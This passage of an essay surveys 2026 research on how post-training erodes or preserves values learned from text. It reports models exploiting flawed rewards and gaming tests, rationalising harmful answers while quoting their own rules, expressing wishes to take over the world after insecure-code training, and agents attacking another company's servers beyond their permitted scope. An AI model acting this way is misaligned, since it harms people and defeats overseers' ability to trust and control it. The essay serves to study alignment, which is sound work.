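Later training can also weaken values without opposing them. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) began with models that had learned compassion for animals from *midtraining*, an extra stage of prediction on selected documents late in pretraining. Training them to be helpful then weakened this compassion, while training them to write code preserved it. This held for two datasets and two training methods. It may be an example of Pope's rule of thumb that training mostly affects behavior in similar situations, since a conversation about animals is more like other helpful conversations than like programming.

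Training on ordinary educational material can also weaken a model's values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that 60,000 samples of such material about chemistry did so in every model tested. Models that had learned their values from the start of pretraining kept their lead over the others, but were no better at keeping their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Direct attempts succeeded about 2 per cent of the time before the chemistry training and 20 to 60 per cent of the time after it. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples restored the resistance and most of the values, which suggests that norms in models, as in human communities, last longer when they are regularly reinforced.

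### When words and choices come apart

All of this evidence concerns what models say. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compares what a model says with what it does in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew or follow a Charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work and never mentions price.

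In midtraining, some models read about dispatchers who follow the Charter and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. This stage covered 190 million tokens in the main experiment, and the largest models had about 110 billion parameters. Every model then trained on the same 8,192 examples of assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the researchers tested assignments where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, while the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The later examples were identical, so the difference came from the text the models had read in midtraining.

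The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases where the dispatcher broke the Charter to save money, the Charter model's rate of following it fell from 90 per cent to 13 per cent. The model also began to abandon the Charter more often as the Charter's crew became more expensive.

Yet conversation alone would not have revealed the change. The model's knowledge of the Charter was as good as before, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit. If a value has to make an outcome matter to a learner's choices, the model had lost most of the value, even though its opinion of the Charter remained the same.

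The 164 examples were also text for the model to imitate, so the result doesn't clearly show that a little experience outweighed a lot of culture. The result is also less surprising because all 8,192 examples were consistent with a dispatcher who always picks the cheapest crew. The 164 ruled out a dispatcher who always follows the Charter, and the other 8,028 were consistent with both.

Baines and colleagues also trained a different model with reward instead of examples, on the same kind of assignment, where both motives lead to the same answer. With examples, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. This counts against the combined account's prediction that the same reward should produce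 different values in models that have read different text. A plausible reason is that comparing prices is an easier way to earn the reward than applying the Charter's rules, so training strengthened that approach more often.

When the model wrote out its reasoning first, reinforcement learning reduced the Charter's influence only slightly. But the model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter, used them to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

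The Charter models were also poor at following rules they had only read about. After training on examples that illustrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, one model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that hadn't read the Charter. The benefit shrank when the midtraining documents described those clauses without showing anyone apply them. Pangolin's German may have been an easy case, since it was one simple rule with nothing competing against it. Most of these results come from a single training run in a fictional world, and AI companies may have better methods.

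### Can the same behaviour teach different values?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws when users asked for ordinary code. The models then began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that it can also arise in realistic post-training.

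Other researchers found that they could largely prevent a model trained on the same insecure code from becoming broadly misaligned by changing the request so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. This is called *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

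They suggest that training on an answer makes a model more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Some simple probabilities show how this could work. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent sure that the assistant it is portraying is conscientious and 1 per cent sure that it is malicious. A conscientious assistant puts a security flaw in ordinary code one time in 1,000, and a malicious one does so half the time. After one example of flawed code, the probability of malice is

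(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83 per cent

If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters might supply it 90 per cent of the time, so the probability of malice would stay at 1 per cent. Real training is more gradual, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training consists only of this kind of updating. Still, the calculation explains why training on the same code can have such different effects, depending on what the user asked for.

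It also means we can't work out what a reward will teach just by looking at what it rewards. A shard theorist can accept this, because strengthening "do what the user asked" is different from strengthening "harm the user without telling him". The girl who thinks about beef and the girl who thinks about her grandmother's pride could likewise learn different values from the same smile. But shard theory doesn't explain why a model would connect flawed code with taking over the world. The maze network couldn't have made that connection, because it wasn't trained on human writing. The language model must have learned it from human writing, where people who sabotage their clients tend to be unpleasant in other ways.

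Changing what an act means to a model seems to work best while the model is performing the act. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an experiment by Jose and Stastny in which a model first read documents that presented exploiting flawed rewards as acceptable. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment once the model had learned to exploit such rewards. Even with inoculation, a model trained on insecure code learns to write it on request.

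### Is training a choice among characters?

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic draw on these results to give a general account. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to portray many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain what users see. This view is close to the combined account. They say that the idea isn't new and that they don't know how complete it is.

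The best evidence comes from inside the models. In a model that had become misaligned, researchers found a pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona", and they could increase or reduce the model's bad behaviour by changing this pattern. The pattern also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. This resembles the maze experiment, but here the researchers adjusted the representation of a type of character instead of the cheese's position. Other researchers found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It existed before post-training, when it represented helpful, professional humans.

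*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also fits this picture. It tracked a model's internal features through 13 stages of reinforcement learning and found that only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the layers nearest the output. Many of the features that strengthened concerned formatting and the layout of reasoning. This suggests that reward adjusted what the model already had. However, the study didn't examine values, and a small change near the output can change behaviour a lot.

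One of Anthropic's own tests is harder to interpret. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task that Claude usually prefers, and tails meant a harmful one. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model was close to even across many versions of this test. A preference that belonged only to the Assistant shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands. Perhaps the model predicted that a story about the Assistant would go well, or perhaps post-training had created preferences that don't belong to any character.

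Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without characters, since programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more reinforcement learning could make their account less accurate. They hadn't noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they were reporting an impression rather than a measurement.

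Like shard theory, the account is better at explaining results afterward than at predicting them. If training on one bad habit produces another, we can usually imagine a person who has both. When a model does something no human character would do, such as giving two answers to the same sum, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model's limited ability to portray the character. That may well be right, but it leaves few results that could count against the account. The account would be more convincing if researchers used the pretraining text to predict which habits will spread together, then trained models to check.

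### Can reward override what text supplied?

Khursheed and colleagues tested this by teaching a 20-billion-parameter model a set of rules and then rewarding it for breaking them. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, and prefer American options and certain cheeses. The original model had neither of these last two preferences, so they made its progress easy to measure. The researchers taught the rules with documents, examples and rewards until the model nearly always chose the right cheese and the American company.

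In one experiment, training rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been disguised in a particular way. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. Models that had learned the rules reached 60 per cent by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps. The rule about harm may have had little to do with this delay, because a model that had learned only the other rules was delayed about as much.

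The rules did affect the models' written reasoning. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models that knew the rules argued that the rules didn't apply, in one case because the item was "just a small weapon". After the same rewards, the original model argued this way only 34 per cent of the time and often gave no justification at all. The girl who argues about gravy also has to know her family's rule, but she usually follows it, whereas these models mostly used the vocabulary of their rules without following them.

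In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for exploiting flaws in programming tests. The models with rules again learned to exploit them. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the rules in conversation, the models didn't exploit the tests any less, as we would expect if values depend on the contexts in which reward arrived.

More of what the models had learned from text survived in behaviour that was not directly rewarded. On written tasks quite unlike the programming tests, the models with rules exploited flaws about half as often as the original model after the same training. Learning to answer the disguised requests made the original model lie more, but barely affected the other models' honesty. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, while the preference for America often faded, even when the rewards did not discourage it. The relative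 strength of text and reward alone does not explain why one arbitrary preference outlasted the other.

Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons they gave for the rules. Some models learned the rules without reasons, some learned that the rules were binding because their constitution assigned them, and some learned that each rule served American interests. The reasons made little difference to the models, whereas 7-year-olds were more strongly influenced by testimony that appealed to a principle. But American interests were an odd principle to use, since "Don't help anyone cause serious harm, because it would damage trust in American AI" is unlikely to make anybody care about the victims.

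The researchers deliberately used artificial rewards and trained one fairly small model only once on each set of rules. They suggest that similar conflicts between reward and character might have contributed to real incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their permitted scope, but carried it out anyway. This is another case where a model could state a rule while breaking it, though nobody has shown that reward caused the attack.

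Results from the AI companies are mixed. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models then learned to reason, while Anthropic researchers found that they could persist through reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values learned from text last when later rewards don't favour the opposite behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for America faded even though later rewards didn't oppose it.

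Grammar and the usual meanings of words are also conventions that a model learns from human text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning has drifted from ordinary language, sometimes until people can't read it. Their developers rewarded correct final answers but neither rewarded nor penalised the reasoning that led to them. When training no longer penalises departures from these conventions, they can decay even though nothing rewards breaking them.

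Reward might also protect values. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for beneficial traits were harder to corrupt with harmful examples afterwards, particularly on tests that didn't resemble those examples. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning of this kind, so the effect might not depend on which traits were rewarded. A large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change regardless.
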